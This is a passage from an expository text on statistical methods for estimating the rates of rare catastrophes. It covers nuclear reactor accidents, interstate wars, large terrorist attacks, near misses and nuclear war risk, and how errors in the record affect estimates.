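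An analyst does not have to either include the less relevant cases fully or drop them. Another option is to give them a weight w between 0 and 1 and apply it to both the cases and their exposure. Under the table's assumptions, level 3 work without viruses had four infections in 1,200 laboratory-years, and virus work had none in 400. The estimated rate for viruses is then

4w / (1,200w + 400)

Lipsitch and Inglesby in effect chose w = 1, which gives 0.25%. Fouchier excluded bacterial infections, which corresponds to w = 0 and gives zero. A weight of one half gives 0.20%, and a weight of one tenth gives 0.08%, or about one infection per 1,300 laboratory-years before any allowance for better equipment and training. The infection record cannot determine the weight, which depends on how similar the causes of infection are in the two kinds of laboratory. An analyst should therefore give reasons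 for the choice and show the results for other weights.

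## Whether past cases are alike and independent

An estimate that gives bacterial and viral infections equal weight treats the two kinds of laboratory as interchangeable, an assumption statisticians call *exchangeability*. Units are exchangeable if swapping their labels would not change the probability the analyst gives to any pattern of outcomes. For example, if one of three reactors will have an accident, the analyst must consider each equally likely to be the one. The reactors can differ, as long as the analyst doesn't know which is the most dangerous.

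The Poisson model also assumes that events are independent and occur at a constant rate. Few real records meet all these conditions, and how much that matters depends on what the estimate is for.

### One rate for many reactors

Regulators usually know something about which reactors are more dangerous. Siu and colleagues therefore reject worldwide accident counts as a measure of the risk at a particular plant, arguing that it depends on details such as the number of emergency diesel generators, the layout of the equipment and the hazards at the site. Recent engineering estimates of the risk at 61 American reactors, all under the same regulator, differed by a factor of 25, from about 4 × 10⁻⁶ to 1 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year. Siu and colleagues also argue that safety has changed, because operators have modified plants after real accidents and studies of hypothetical ones.

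The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission used this argument when the owner of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio applied to renew its licence. A public comment called the owner's safety analysis inadequate because it did not use the general accident record. The commission's staff disagreed, writing that worldwide statistics do not account for differences in design, procedures and regulation, or for the lessons of past accidents.

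The argument is weaker when the forecast is for a whole fleet. Suppose half of a hundred reactors each have a core damage rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵ a year and the other half each have a rate of 9 × 10⁻⁵. The fleet's total rate is 0.005 a year, the same as if every reactor had the average rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, and the number of accidents still follows a Poisson distribution. The average is five times too high for the safer reactors and too low for the others, but it gives the right forecast for the fleet until the mix of reactors changes.

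Engineering models also rely on exchangeability. Engineers estimate failure rates for components such as pumps and valves from pooled operating experience, and the models combine these rates. Siu and colleagues consider the assumption approximately valid for components, but not for whole plants.

They also accept that if a worldwide rate differs greatly from the engineering estimates, modellers have a reason to check their methods for problems. The six cases left in Cochran's 2012 data give a rate almost eight times the average engineering estimate for American plants. Either the models omit something or the world's past reactors were more dangerous than American ones are now, and the worldwide rate alone isn't enough to tell which.

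Wortman, Kee and Kannan (2021), in *Is Core Damage Frequency and Informative Risk Metric?*, argue that standard models of reactor core damage contain an error. The models multiply the rate of dangerous disturbances by the share of time when the reactor's protections are unavailable, which is correct only if disturbances are equally likely at all times. Suppose the protections are unavailable 1% of the time, and disturbances occur 0.1 times a year normally but at a rate of 0.5 a year during that 1%, perhaps because maintenance causes both. The true rate of core damage is 0.005 a year, but the model gives about 0.001.

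Wortman and colleagues conclude that the estimates are too optimistic for regulators to use. But the model would overstate the danger if operators took so much care during maintenance that disturbances became rarer. Wortman and colleagues identify a possible fault but don't show that it explains the eightfold gap.

### Events that come in groups

Rose and Sweeting's four accidents included six core melts, which were not independent because one tsunami caused three of them. A fairly simple correction to the interval accounts for this dependence.

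Suppose that accidents follow a Poisson model with an expected number A, and that each damages m reactors, where m varies. The expected number of damaged reactors is A × E[m], where E[m] is the average of m. Accidents of each size form their own Poisson process, and counting each accident m times multiplies the variance by m². The total variance is therefore A × E[m²]. For a Poisson count the variance equals the mean, so grouping increases the variance by a factor of

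E[m²] / E[m]

For groups of 1, 1, 1 and 3, E[m] is 6/4 = 1.5 and E[m²] is (1 + 1 + 1 + 9)/4 = 3. The variance is 3/1.5 = 2 times what the Poisson model implies, so the six core melts carry about as much information as three independent events. Dividing the square of the total by the sum of the squared group sizes gives the same answer, 36/12 = 3.

The four accidents are equivalent to only three independent events because chance affects both the number of accidents and the number of reactors damaged in each. They would have counted as four if each had damaged the same number of reactors. An accident that damages many reactors adds little information. If a fifth accident destroyed five reactors, the number of melted cores would rise from six to eleven, but the equivalent number of independent events would rise only from 3.0 to 3.3.

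Doubling the Garwood limits for three events gives a rough interval for the rate per reactor. Over 14,766 reactor-years, it runs from 0.8 × 10⁻⁴ to 11.9 × 10⁻⁴, compared with 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ to 8.8 × 10⁻⁴ if the six melts had been independent. Even the wider interval is uncertain, because all the extra variance comes from Fukushima, and an analyst using the same method in 2010 would have found no grouping.

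### The negative binomial model

Counts are *overdispersed* if their variance is greater than their mean. Grouping is one cause, and another is a rate that differs between periods or places. If the rate follows a gamma distribution with mean μ and shape k, the counts follow a *negative binomial* distribution. The probability of exactly n events is

P(n) = [k(k + 1)…(k + n − 1) / n!] × (k/(k + μ))^k × (μ/(k + μ))^n

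where the bracket equals 1 if n is zero. The variance is μ + μ²/k, so a small k means strong overdispersion, and a very large k brings the model back to the Poisson.

If a disaster happens four times a century on average, doubling the variance (k = 4) raises the share of centuries with one event or none from 9% to 19%, and the share with eight or more from 5% to 11%. A forecaster who ignores overdispersion will therefore underestimate the chance of both very quiet and very bad centuries.

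Mild overdispersion is hard to detect in a short record. With 36 events in 12 equal periods, the variance must exceed the mean by about 80% before the usual test rejects the Poisson model at the 5% level.

Rose and Sweeting tested Sovacool's list of 99 nuclear events for overdispersion by comparing each year's count with their model's prediction. The standardised differences had a standard deviation of 0.982, close to the 1 that a Poisson model implies, so they concluded that it was reasonable to give every reactor the same rate in a given year. But the test could hardly have shown otherwise, because when accidents are this rare, even large differences between reactors would raise the variance of the yearly totals by less than 1%, and fixed differences would not raise it at all. The test is better at detecting years in which many reactors fail together.

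Conflicts between states can also look independent when counted together but cluster within pairs of states. In *Testing the Power-Law Hypothesis of the Inter-Conflict Interval* (2023), Okamoto, Yoshimoto and colleagues measured 2,369 gaps between successive conflicts in the same pair from 1816 to 2014. Their conflicts include threats and displays of force as well as wars. Between about 250 and 20,000 days, the probability of a gap of length x was proportional to x^(−1.3). Half the gaps in that range would be shorter than about three years, though the average would be about eight. Two states that clashed recently are therefore far more likely to clash again soon than two that have been at peace for decades, and a worldwide average would be a poor forecast for either pair.

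### Whether reactors became safer

Engineers who discover a new way for a reactor's protections to fail will try to eliminate it. Wortman and colleagues point out that good engineering therefore works against a constant rate. Rose and Sweeting tested whether accidents had become rarer as the industry gained experience. They modelled the rate per reactor-year as

α × exp(−βN)

where N is the number of reactor-years that the world had accumulated by then. If β is zero, there has been no learning, and if it is positive, the rate has fallen. Four core melts were too few for the test, so they used two longer lists that include minor accidents.

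The first list, from the Guardian, had 16 accidents at power reactors. The estimated rate fell from 0.0012 per reactor-year in 1956 to 0.0009 in 2011, but chance alone would produce a trend at least this strong 78% of the time. The decline depended on one accident in 1957, when the world had very few reactors. With the years before 1958 left out, the estimated rate rose instead, but that increase could also be due to chance.

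Rose and Sweeting fitted a more flexible curve to the second list, Sovacool's, which allowed for faster learning at the start. The estimated rate fell from 0.010 per reactor-year in 1963 to 0.004 in 2010. If there had been no learning in the later years, a trend this strong would have had a probability of 2.9%.

The two lists do not contradict each other. The Guardian list's sixteen accidents are too few to show the decline in Sovacool's list, but their 95% interval, which runs from a nearly fourfold rise to a sixfold fall, easily includes it.

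The decline in the longer list may not be entirely due to learning. The United States had 14.5 listed events per 1,000 reactor-years, and the rest of the world had 3.7. If American reactors had gone from half of the world's fleet to a quarter, the combined rate would have fallen from 9.1 to 6.4, or by 30%, without any reactor becoming safer. Estimating the trend separately within each country avoids this problem. Changes in reporting are harder to correct for. If older minor events are more likely to be missing from the list, the true decline was steeper than the estimate.

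### How often a test detects a real decline

The *power* of a test is the probability that it detects a change of a given size. Suppose 30 events fall within two equal periods, and the rate in the second is half the rate in the first. On average, 20 events will be in the first period and 10 in the second.

If the rate had stayed the same, each event would have been equally likely to fall in either period. A two-sided test at the 5% level rejects a constant rate if the second period has nine events or fewer, or 21 or more. Once the rate has halved, each event has a one-third chance of falling in the second period, and the probability of nine or fewer is

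Σ C(30, j) × (1/3)^j × (2/3)^(30−j), for j from 0 to 9

where C(30, j) is the number of ways to choose j events out of 30. This comes to 43%, so the test will miss a halving of the danger more often than it finds one.

An analyst who decided beforehand to look only for a decline could also reject at ten events, which raises the power to 58%. Reaching 80% with the two-sided test takes about 70 events. Larger changes are easier to detect, and 30 events would reveal a fourfold fall 94% of the time. If the events come in groups that double the variance, 30 events carry only about as much information as 15 independent ones, and the power to detect a halving drops to roughly 21%.

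Low power also exaggerates the declines that analysts detect. With 30 events, a decline is significant only if at least 21 occur in the first period and at most nine in the second, so any significant decline is estimated to be at least 57%, even when the true decline is 50%.

### Interstate wars since 1823

The physicist Lewis Fry Richardson proposed in the 1940s that new wars follow a Poisson process with a constant rate. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, tested this on the 95 interstate wars that began between 1823 and 2003 and killed at least 1,000 people in battle. A new war started every 1.91 years on average. The gaps between wars were compatible with Richardson's model, since data generated by the model would fit it this poorly about 13% of the time.

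Clauset then asked whether large wars had become rarer after 1945, in the period historians call the "long peace". Large wars were those in the top quarter of the record, with at least 26,625 battle deaths. Nineteen began from 1823 to 1939, or one every 6.2 years. Only five began from 1940 to 2003, or one every 12.8 years.

Clauset simulated many alternative histories to see whether chance could explain the difference. Each kept the real starting dates and gave every war a size drawn at random from the 95 real ones. In 62% of these histories, at least one stretch of 64 years or more had five or fewer large wars. The long peace is therefore compatible with an unchanging risk of large wars.

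The 62% is high partly because the quiet stretch could come at any point in the simulated history. If someone had predicted in 1940 that large wars would become rarer, a fair test would have used only the years that followed. Under a constant rate, the chance that five or fewer of the 24 large wars fall in the last 64 of the 181 years is about 10%. That is stronger evidence of a change than the 62%, but still weak. However, people noticed the long peace only after it had lasted for decades, which is a good reason to prefer Clauset's test, which allows for a quiet stretch at any time.

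Neither version has much power. If the rate of large wars had halved in 1940, a two-sided test of these 24 wars would have detected the change only about 21% of the time. Clauset acknowledges that the small sample makes changes hard to detect, and concludes only that any change cannot have been dramatic. According to the simulations, the post-war pattern would have to continue for about another hundred years after 2003 to become statistically significant. Even with no large wars at all in that time, reaching significance would take only a few decades less.

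The comparison also depends heavily on the two world wars. Ten of the nineteen earlier large wars began between 1914 and 1939. That leaves nine from 1823 to 1913, or about one every ten years, which is not very different from the post-war rate.

### Studies that find a decline

Several statisticians have disputed Clauset's conclusion. A reply published by the University of Oslo describes it as a failure to reject the hypothesis of no change, which is weaker than evidence that nothing changed. *Statistical sightings of better angels* (Nygård, Hjort and Cunen, 2020) found that the distribution of battle deaths in the same dataset had changed, most probably around 1950. Hjort told the university's magazine Apollon that the change could also have come in 1945 or at the end of the Vietnam War, but that the earlier and later wars clearly differed.

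Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019), in *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, searched for breaks without choosing the dates beforehand. They found breaks around 1910 and 1950, on either side of the world wars, and others in the 1830s and 1994. A forecaster who accepts these breaks has to decide which earlier period, if any, still resembles the present.

These studies conflict with Clauset's result about large wars, because the simulation held the starting dates fixed and so also tested the sizes of wars. Clauset only checked whether each war was above a threshold. An analysis of the whole distribution uses more of the record, so it can have more statistical power. But a change in deaths per war does not show that wars start less often, and Clauset's evidence that wars start at a constant rate is compatible with a decline in their size.

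The choice of exposure can also create or remove a trend. Van Weezel (2020), in *Decline of war or end of positive check?*, examined 570 wars from 1816 to 2007, including civil wars. Deaths per war showed no convincing decline. After dividing deaths by world population, van Weezel put the probability of a decline from 1947 onwards at 66% or more, odds of only about two to one.

Clauset objects to dividing by world population because it assumes that everyone in the world contributes equally to every war, which implies that doubling Canada's population would make a war in Yemen deadlier. Dividing the number of wars by the number of pairs of states raises a similar problem. If the number of states grew from 50 to 190, the number of pairs would grow from 1,225 to 17,955, and a constant number of wars a year would look like a 93% decline. Dividing by population makes sense for estimating one person's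 risk of dying in battle, but a government that wants to know how many wars to expect should divide by the number of years.

The latest figures do not support a continuing decline. Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026) reports eight conflicts between states in 2025, up from two in 2023 and the most since its data begin in 1946. *Conflict trends* (Rustad, 2026) reports four in 2024. These counts include conflicts too small for Clauset's dataset, and they count a continuing conflict again each year, so the three figures are not independent. But the war between Russia and Ukraine caused 94,700 deaths in 2025 alone, more than three times Clauset's threshold for a large war.

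### Giving old cases less weight

If the rate may have changed, an analyst can give recent cases more weight, for example by using a half-life. With a half-life of 25 years, an event from 25 years ago counts as half an event and one from 50 years ago as a quarter. The analyst weights each year's exposure the same way.

Discounting makes the estimate less precise, as if it were based on only (Σw)²/Σw² equally weighted events, where w is the weight of each event. This is the formula for grouped core melts, with weights in place of group sizes. The table applies it to a record of 30 events spread evenly over 150 years. The last column shows how far the estimate would exceed the current rate, on average, if the rate had halved 50 years ago.

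| Half-life | Equivalent number of events | Standard deviation of the estimate | Overestimate if the rate halved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No discounting | 30 | 18% | 67% |
| 50 years | 22 | 21% | 43% |
| 25 years | 14 | 27% | 24% |
| 10 years | 6 | 42% | 3% |

A short half-life nearly removes the error from old cases, but the estimate then depends on about six events. If the rate has not changed, discounting old cases only adds noise. The record is little help in choosing a half-life, since a test on 30 events would probably miss a halving of the rate. The half-life should therefore depend on what the analyst knows about the causes, such as how quickly operators replace old equipment.

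The same trade-off applies to cases from other places. In Siu and colleagues' 90% intervals for the rate of core damage, the upper limit is about four times the lower when the rate is estimated from the six accidents worldwide, but nearly sixty times when it is estimated from the one American accident. The American interval is more relevant to an American plant, but it is wide enough to contain the entire worldwide interval.

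The full record of large wars from 1823 to 2003 gives an average of one every 7.5 years, with a 95% interval of 5 to 12 years. The wars since 1940 alone give one every 12.8 years, with an interval of 5.5 to 39 years. A forecaster who is convinced that the world changed after 1945 should use the second estimate, although its interval still includes the full record's average.

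## Learning about large events from smaller ones and near misses

An analyst can enlarge a small sample of catastrophes by adding smaller events and near misses. Small terrorist attacks far outnumber large ones, and safety equipment at nuclear reactors fails far more often than reactor cores melt. The analyst must assume that large events follow the same size distribution as the small ones used to study them. If the sample includes near misses, the analyst also needs the probability that each would have become a catastrophe.

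### Power-law tails

A distribution of event sizes has a *power-law tail* if, above some minimum size m, the probability density of size x is proportional to x^(−α). Of the events above the minimum, the share that reach at least size x is then (x/m)^(−(α−1)). Multiplying this share by the rate of all events above the minimum gives the rate of large ones:

rate(x) = rate(m) × (x/m)^(−(α−1))

If α is 2.4, attacks that kill at least 100 people are 25 times rarer than attacks that kill at least ten, and attacks that kill at least 1,000 are 25 times rarer again.

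Suppose that 1,000 attacks in 40 years each killed at least ten people, an average of 25 a year. An attack that kills 2,749 people, the reported toll in New York on 11 September 2001, is 275 times the minimum size. With a power-law exponent of α = 2.4, about one attack in 2,600 is at least that large, or one every 104 years on average. With α = 2.21, the average is one every 36 years. This small change in the exponent raises the probability of at least one such attack in 40 years from 32% to 67%.

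The usual estimate of α from n events of sizes x₁ to xₙ is

α = 1 + n / Σ ln(xᵢ/m)

and its standard error is about (α − 1)/√n. For an exponent of 2.4, that is 0.04 with 1,000 events and 0.23 with 36. With only 36 events, a change of one standard error multiplies or divides the estimated rate of a 9/11-sized attack by 3.7. For an attack just ten times the minimum size, the factor is 1.7. A few dozen events can therefore support a short extrapolation much better than a long one.

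### Another attack as large as 9/11

Clauset and Woodard (2013) applied this approach to 13,274 deadly attacks worldwide from 1968 to 2007 in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*. They estimated the probability of at least one attack in that period as large as the September 11 attack in New York. They first removed that attack from the data, so the largest remaining was a truck bombing in Sinjar, Iraq, that killed about 500 people.

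They then used the *bootstrap*, which imitates chance variation by drawing new samples from the real record. Each sample had as many attacks as the record, drawn at random with replacement, so some attacks appeared several times and others not at all. They fitted a tail to each sample and calculated the probability of at least one 9/11-sized attack. They repeated this 10,000 times for each model and averaged the probabilities.

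| Model of the tail | Probability of at least one attack, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Power law, minimum size fixed at 10 deaths | 30% | 20% to 41% |
| Power law, minimum size estimated | 35% | 18% to 67% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 12% to 27% |
| Log-normal | 11% | 6% to 17% |

The stretched exponential and log-normal distributions also allow very large events, but their tails eventually fall faster than a power law. The data could not show which of the three was correct. Clauset and Woodard declined to average the models because an average could have a narrow interval that hid this uncertainty. Their headline range of 11–35% covers the four estimates, and the intervals together run from 6% to 67%.

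The second power law has the widest interval because the minimum size also affects the exponent. In 15% of the samples, the best-fitting minimum was four or five deaths and the exponent averaged 2.21 instead of 2.40.

Extrapolation gives a much more precise estimate than counting. If we count one attack in 40 years, the upper limit of the 90% interval for the expected number is 92 times the lower limit. Using the first power law reduces that ratio to 2.3, but only if we assume that the law's shape is correct. If any of the four models could be right, the ratio is about 17.

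Clauset and Woodard concluded that 9/11 was not a statistical outlier. They called this conclusion highly robust, and it is, since none of their models gives such an attack a very low probability. The exact probability is less certain. International attacks, in which the attacker and the target come from different countries, make up 12% of the database and have a heavier tail. A model fitted to these attacks alone gives a 48% chance of at least one as large as 9/11. This conflicts with the 11–35% estimated for the whole database, which must be at least as likely to contain such an attack as any part of it. Fitting each type of weapon separately gives 56%.

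The forecast for 2012 to 2021 depended even more on the number of attacks than on the model. The probability of another 9/11-sized attack was 4% to 12% with 400 deadly attacks a year, 19% to 46% with 2,000 (about the level of 2007), and 64% to 94% with 10,000.

### Objections to pooling attacks

The journal published the paper with several comments. Paddock (2013), in *Editorial*, reports that the commentators questioned how to model extreme events and whether attacks are independent and come from the same distribution. *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2013) describes the difficulty of deciding which events are terrorism and expresses doubt that forecasters can predict rare events from previous history alone. Mohler (2014), in another comment under the same title, cites models in which one attack temporarily makes others more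 likely.

Clustering makes the interval too narrow, though it does not by itself change the expected number of large attacks. Mixing different kinds of attack is a more serious problem. The yearly number of deadly attacks rose from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, largely because of the conflicts in Iraq and Afghanistan. The pooled tail therefore largely describes insurgent attacks in two wars, and it is unclear how much we can learn from them about attacks like the one on New York with hijacked airliners.

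Clauset and Woodard found that the share of deadly attacks that killed at least ten people stayed at about 8% as the number of attacks rose, and they got a similar probability from data that ended in 1998. The distribution of sizes was therefore fairly stable over the range that contains most of the data. We still have to assume that the same distribution extends to the largest attack, which killed 2,749 people, because no other attack in the record killed a quarter as many.

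### Nuclear accidents that break the pattern

Extrapolating from smaller events will understate the danger if the largest events have different causes. *Of disasters and dragon kings*, by Spencer Wheatley, Benjamin Sovacool and Didier Sornette, looks for such events among 174 nuclear incidents and accidents. A "dragon-king" is an extreme event that does not belong to the same distribution as smaller ones, for instance because a failure grows into an uncontrollable cascade.

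The clearest sign that the largest nuclear accidents don't follow the same pattern as smaller ones is the amount of radiation released, measured on a magnitude scale where each step means ten times as much. Fifteen events had a magnitude above 3.5. The curve fitted to them implies that only about one should exceed magnitude 7, but four did: Chernobyl, Fukushima, Three Mile Island and the 1957 explosion of nuclear waste at Kyshtym in the Soviet Union. All four lie between 7 and 8, and no events lie between 5 and this group. A model with a separate group for the largest releases fits significantly better than one without (p = 0.04).

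That is modest evidence from fifteen events, especially since Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette saw a tight cluster and then chose a test suited to one. It also depends on the score for Three Mile Island, where other accounts describe the release as small. For financial damage, the evidence that the three costliest accidents don't fit the pattern is weaker (p ≈ 0.1).

Even without dragon-kings, the costs have an extremely heavy tail. For accidents since 1980 that cost at least $20 million, α − 1 is about 0.55. When this number is below 1, the theoretical distribution has an infinite average cost, and in a real record the largest event can account for most of the total. Fukushima accounts for about 60% of the total cost of all 174 events. The expected yearly loss therefore depends on the largest accident the analyst considers possible. It is about $1.5 billion if no accident can cost more than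 Fukushima, and about $5.5 billion if one can cost ten times as much.

After 1980 the median cost of a nuclear accident fell from $283 million to $77 million, but the tail of the cost distribution became heavier. Someone extrapolating from the smaller accidents would have concluded that disasters on the scale of Fukushima were becoming rarer. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette suggest that safety improvements may suppress moderate accidents without preventing extreme ones. They estimate that an accident as costly as Fukushima happens once every 75 years on average, but warn of "tremendous estimation uncertainty".

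### Precursors of core damage

In nuclear engineering, a *precursor* is an event that did not damage a reactor's core but would have if more things had gone wrong. For example, the tsunami that led to the 2011 meltdowns at Fukushima Daiichi also flooded Fukushima Daini, a nearby plant. One of Daini's four outside power lines survived, and the operators kept the reactors under control.

Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, explain how to estimate an accident rate from near misses, or precursors. For each precursor, engineers enter the failures that happened into a model of the plant and calculate the probability that the remaining protections would also have failed. This is the *conditional core damage probability*. The sum of these probabilities over all precursors estimates the expected number of core damage accidents, and dividing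 it by the reactor-years gives a rate.

Suppose that 2,000 reactor-years produced 100 precursors with a 0.001 conditional probability of leading to an accident, ten with 0.01 and one with 0.1. Each group contributes 0.1 expected accidents, so the total is 0.3 and the rate is 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year. A direct count would probably have found no accidents, since the chance of none is 74%.

Precursors are much more common than core damage, so analysts can use them to detect changes that core damage counts are too small to show. Wheatley and colleagues found that the American core damage rate fell about a hundredfold after Three Mile Island. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had estimated the rate at 2.3 × 10⁻³ per reactor-year for 1969–1979, and the precursors support a recent rate below 10⁻⁴.

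The commission gave Three Mile Island a conditional probability of 1, because the core really was damaged. Wheatley and colleagues object that this overcounts, since the valve that stuck open could have closed. In general, suppose a precursor has probability p of causing damage. If analysts record p when it causes none and 1 when it does, the average recorded value is

(1 − p) × p + p × 1 = 2p − p²

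which is nearly twice the correct value when p is small. Analysts should either count accidents or add up conditional probabilities, and not switch to the outcome whenever an accident happens.

Wheatley and colleagues think their result supports the low rates from engineering models. But the conditional probabilities come from the same kind of model, so the two estimates can share errors. About 30% of the significant American precursors between 2000 and 2010 involved something missing from the commission's models. Precursor analysis can reveal such an omission, but the analyst still needs a model to estimate how close the event came to core damage. For events outside the United States, Wheatley and colleagues had to infer the conditional probabilities from INES levels, and they describe the results as very imprecise.

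### Sixty incidents and no probability

No engineering model can supply the conditional probabilities for nuclear war. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) describes 14 ways in which a nuclear war could begin and lists 60 historical incidents. One is the Second World War, the only nuclear war so far. The other 59 range from the Cuban missile crisis to a Japanese cult's purchase of an Australian ranch where it hoped to mine uranium.

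They declined to calculate a probability, writing that it would require "considerable guesswork" and would probably be badly wrong. The result would depend on how close each incident came to war, and experts disagree about that. Some historians argue that many incidents came very close, while Bruno Tertrais argues that none has since 1945. Sources can also conflict about a single event. By one account, a Soviet submarine captain wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo during the Cuban missile crisis and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused. The submarine's communications officer later said that the crew had never been close to firing it intentionally.

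The list is also incomplete. Baum and colleagues searched more thoroughly for some types of incident than for others, and they expect they found a larger share of the American incidents because the United States is relatively open.

A complete list would not solve the main problem. If 59 incidents passed without nuclear war, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/59, or about 5%, for the average chance that an incident leads to war. Over 72 years there were 59/72 incidents a year, so the upper limit on the rate of war is

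59/72 × 3/59 = 3/72

or about 4% a year. The number of incidents cancels out. The result is the same as if the analyst had ignored the list and noted only that 72 years had passed without a nuclear war. The incidents can improve the estimate only if the analyst knows something about how close they came.

### Hellman's estimate

Martin Hellman, the cryptographer who could not agree with Vinton Cerf on the probability of nuclear war, published an estimate in 2008 for one route to it, a crisis over Cuba. Hellman (2012), in *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*, explains the four steps:

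- Three events in 50 years could have started such a crisis, which is 0.06 a year.
- One of the three did, so the rate of crises is 0.02 a year.
- Between 10% and 50% of such crises would lead to the use of a nuclear weapon.
- Between 10% and 50% of those uses would lead to full-scale war.

Multiplying the steps gives 0.02% to 0.5% a year. Hellman called this range a lower bound because it leaves out every other route to war. That is true only if the figures for the last two steps are right, and they are judgements. President Kennedy put the odds of war in 1962 at between one in three and even, but his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put them at about 1%. Hellman discounted Bundy's figure because the Americans had not known about the nuclear torpedoes or the Soviet battlefield nuclear weapons in Cuba. That is a good reason to go above 1%, but it does not establish 10%. With 1%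 instead of 10% at the third step, the range would start at 0.002%.

Baum and colleagues add that Hellman should have used ranges for the first two steps too. The rate of 2% a year is based on a single crisis in 50 years, and its 95% Garwood interval runs from 0.05% to 11% a year.

Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, later gave a simpler estimate of about 1% a year for all routes to nuclear war, with likely bounds of 0.1% and 10%. The upper bound is well supported, because at 10% a year the chance of getting through the 66 years since 1955 without nuclear war would have been about 0.1%. For the lower bound, Hellman reasons that there would be roughly 15 crises like the one in 1962 over 1,000 years, and that at least one would probably end in nuclear war. Hellman (2022), in *CMC at 60*, puts the chance of war in each such crisis above 10%. The probability that at least one of the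 15 leads to war is 79% if the chance for each is 10%, but 14% if it is Bundy's 1%, in which case the argument for the lower bound fails.

### Common and rare precursors

An analyst can use a more common precursor instead of relying on a single crisis. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) starts from false alarms in American missile warning systems. From 1977 to 1983, operators conferred over 999 low-level alarms. Six reached the next level, a threat assessment conference, and none reached the level at which the president would decide whether to launch.

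Low-level alarms are so common that their number adds little uncertainty to an estimate of the risk of nuclear war. But each alarm is many steps away from a war, and nobody has observed the last of those steps. Barrett and colleagues had to assume how likely an alarm is to reach the president and how likely a president is to respond with a launch. Their median estimate for an American or Russian launch in response to a false alarm was 0.9% a year, with a 90% interval from 0.02% to 7%. When they assumed that leaders would never believe an alarm outside a crisis, the median was 0.3% and the interval ran from 0.001% to 5%.

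Using events earlier in the chain therefore shifts the uncertainty from the count to the conditional probability that such an event leads to catastrophe. In the model, the most influential inputs included the time available for a decision and the probability that leaders would launch. The yearly number of threat assessment conferences also mattered, as expected with only six on record.

### Danger or working safeguards

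Hellman compares each year to a coin toss that has so far always landed on the safe side. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the coin teetered on its edge, which suggests that it could easily have landed on the other. The opposite reading is that the safeguards worked every time, so each contained alarm is evidence that they will work again.

More false alarms mean more chances for war, but each contained alarm is also evidence that the next will be contained. With a uniform prior, these two effects nearly cancel. After n contained alarms, the rule of succession puts the chance that the next one leads to war at 1/(n + 2). Ten contained alarms in 50 years give an estimated rate of war of 0.2 × 1/12, or 1.7% a year. A hundred give 2 × 1/102, or 2.0%, so ten times as many near misses raise the estimate by less than a fifth. Barrett and colleagues found a weaker version of this effect when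 they reduced the number of false alarms in their model. The risk fell by a smaller proportion than the number of alarms, because fewer contained alarms meant less evidence that the system contains them.

The number of near misses therefore cannot settle the dispute, but the details of each can help. In 1979 a technician loaded a training tape into a warning computer, which then showed a major Soviet attack. Radar and satellites showed nothing, and the threat assessment conference ended after six minutes. An independent check worked as intended, so this incident is fairly good evidence for the safeguards. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported an American missile, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided not to tell his superiors because he thought it was a false alarm. That outcome depended on one person's judgement, and another officer might have passed on the warning.

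Even a detailed record of a near miss may leave a wide range of estimates for the chance that it would have become a catastrophe. When a bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, in 1961, five of the six safety devices on one of its nuclear bombs failed. If the devices were independent and equally likely to fail, the best estimate of each one's chance of failing is 5/6, which gives a 33% chance that all six would fail. If the sixth was a sturdier kind of switch, the chance could have been far lower. The count of failed devices is the same in both cases, so choosing between them requires knowledge of the switch.

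Hellman uses the supersonic airliner Concorde, which had no fatal accidents until July 2000, as an example of a successful warning. Its tyres had failed at least ten times as often as those of other airliners, and more than a tenth of the failures had punctured a fuel tank. In the fatal crash, a burst tyre ruptured a tank and the leaking fuel caught fire. Before the crash, analysts could have used fuel leaks and fires on other aircraft to estimate the chance that a leak would lead to a fire and a fatal crash.

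This warning looks clearer in hindsight than it did at the time, because Concordes had also had cracked wings and lost parts of their rudders without crashing. For nuclear war, the last steps are also much harder to estimate. Hellman suggests using war games and past failures of conventional deterrence, but players in a war game know that nobody will die, and the leaders who went to war in 1914 did not face nuclear retaliation.

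## Classification errors and cases whose facts are uncertain

An analyst may doubt a case for three reasons, which call for different remedies. The label may be wrong but possible to check, as when a death certificate gives the wrong cause of death and an autopsy would show the right one. The facts may be unknown, and further work may never establish them, as with the origin of COVID-19. Or everyone may agree on the facts but not on the counting rule, such as whether the three reactors that melted at Fukushima count as one accident or three.

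Checking corrects wrong labels, and a probability can express doubt about unknown facts. Neither resolves a disagreement about the rule for classifying cases, which the next section covers.

### False alarms and missing events

A record can include events that don't belong in it and omit events that do. These two errors connect the recorded rate to the true one:

recorded rate = true rate × detection probability + false-positive rate

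The detection probability is the chance that a real event enters the record. The false-positive rate is the number of wrongly included events per unit of exposure. The table shows four situations that would all produce an average of 30 recorded events in a century.

| True events per century | Detection probability | False positives per century | Recorded events per century |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
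| 20 | 90% | 12 | 30 |
| 30 | 100% | 0 | 30 |
| 36 | 75% | 3 | 30 |
| 57 | 50% | 1.5 | 30 |

We cannot tell from the record which row is correct. Wu, Stamey and Kahle (2015), in *A Bayesian Approach to Account for Misclassification and Overdispersion in Count Data*, point out that if true events and false alarms both follow Poisson distributions, the recorded counts do too. All four rows therefore predict the same average and the same scatter. Statisticians call such a model *non-identifiable*, because even a thousand years of records would only make the estimate of the recorded rate more precise and would leave the true rate unknown.

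The analyst needs outside evidence to correct for errors in the record. Suppose a record contains 30 events, and the analyst is confident that 60% to 95% of them are real and that the record contains 50% to 90% of all real events. Estimates of the true number then range from 30 × 0.60/0.90 = 20 to 30 × 0.95/0.50 = 57.

This range does not yet allow for chance. The 95% Garwood interval for 30 recorded events is 20.2 to 42.8. Applying the same extreme corrections to its limits gives an expected number of true events between 13 and 81. The upper limit is then about six times the lower, compared with about twice for 30 events with no errors.

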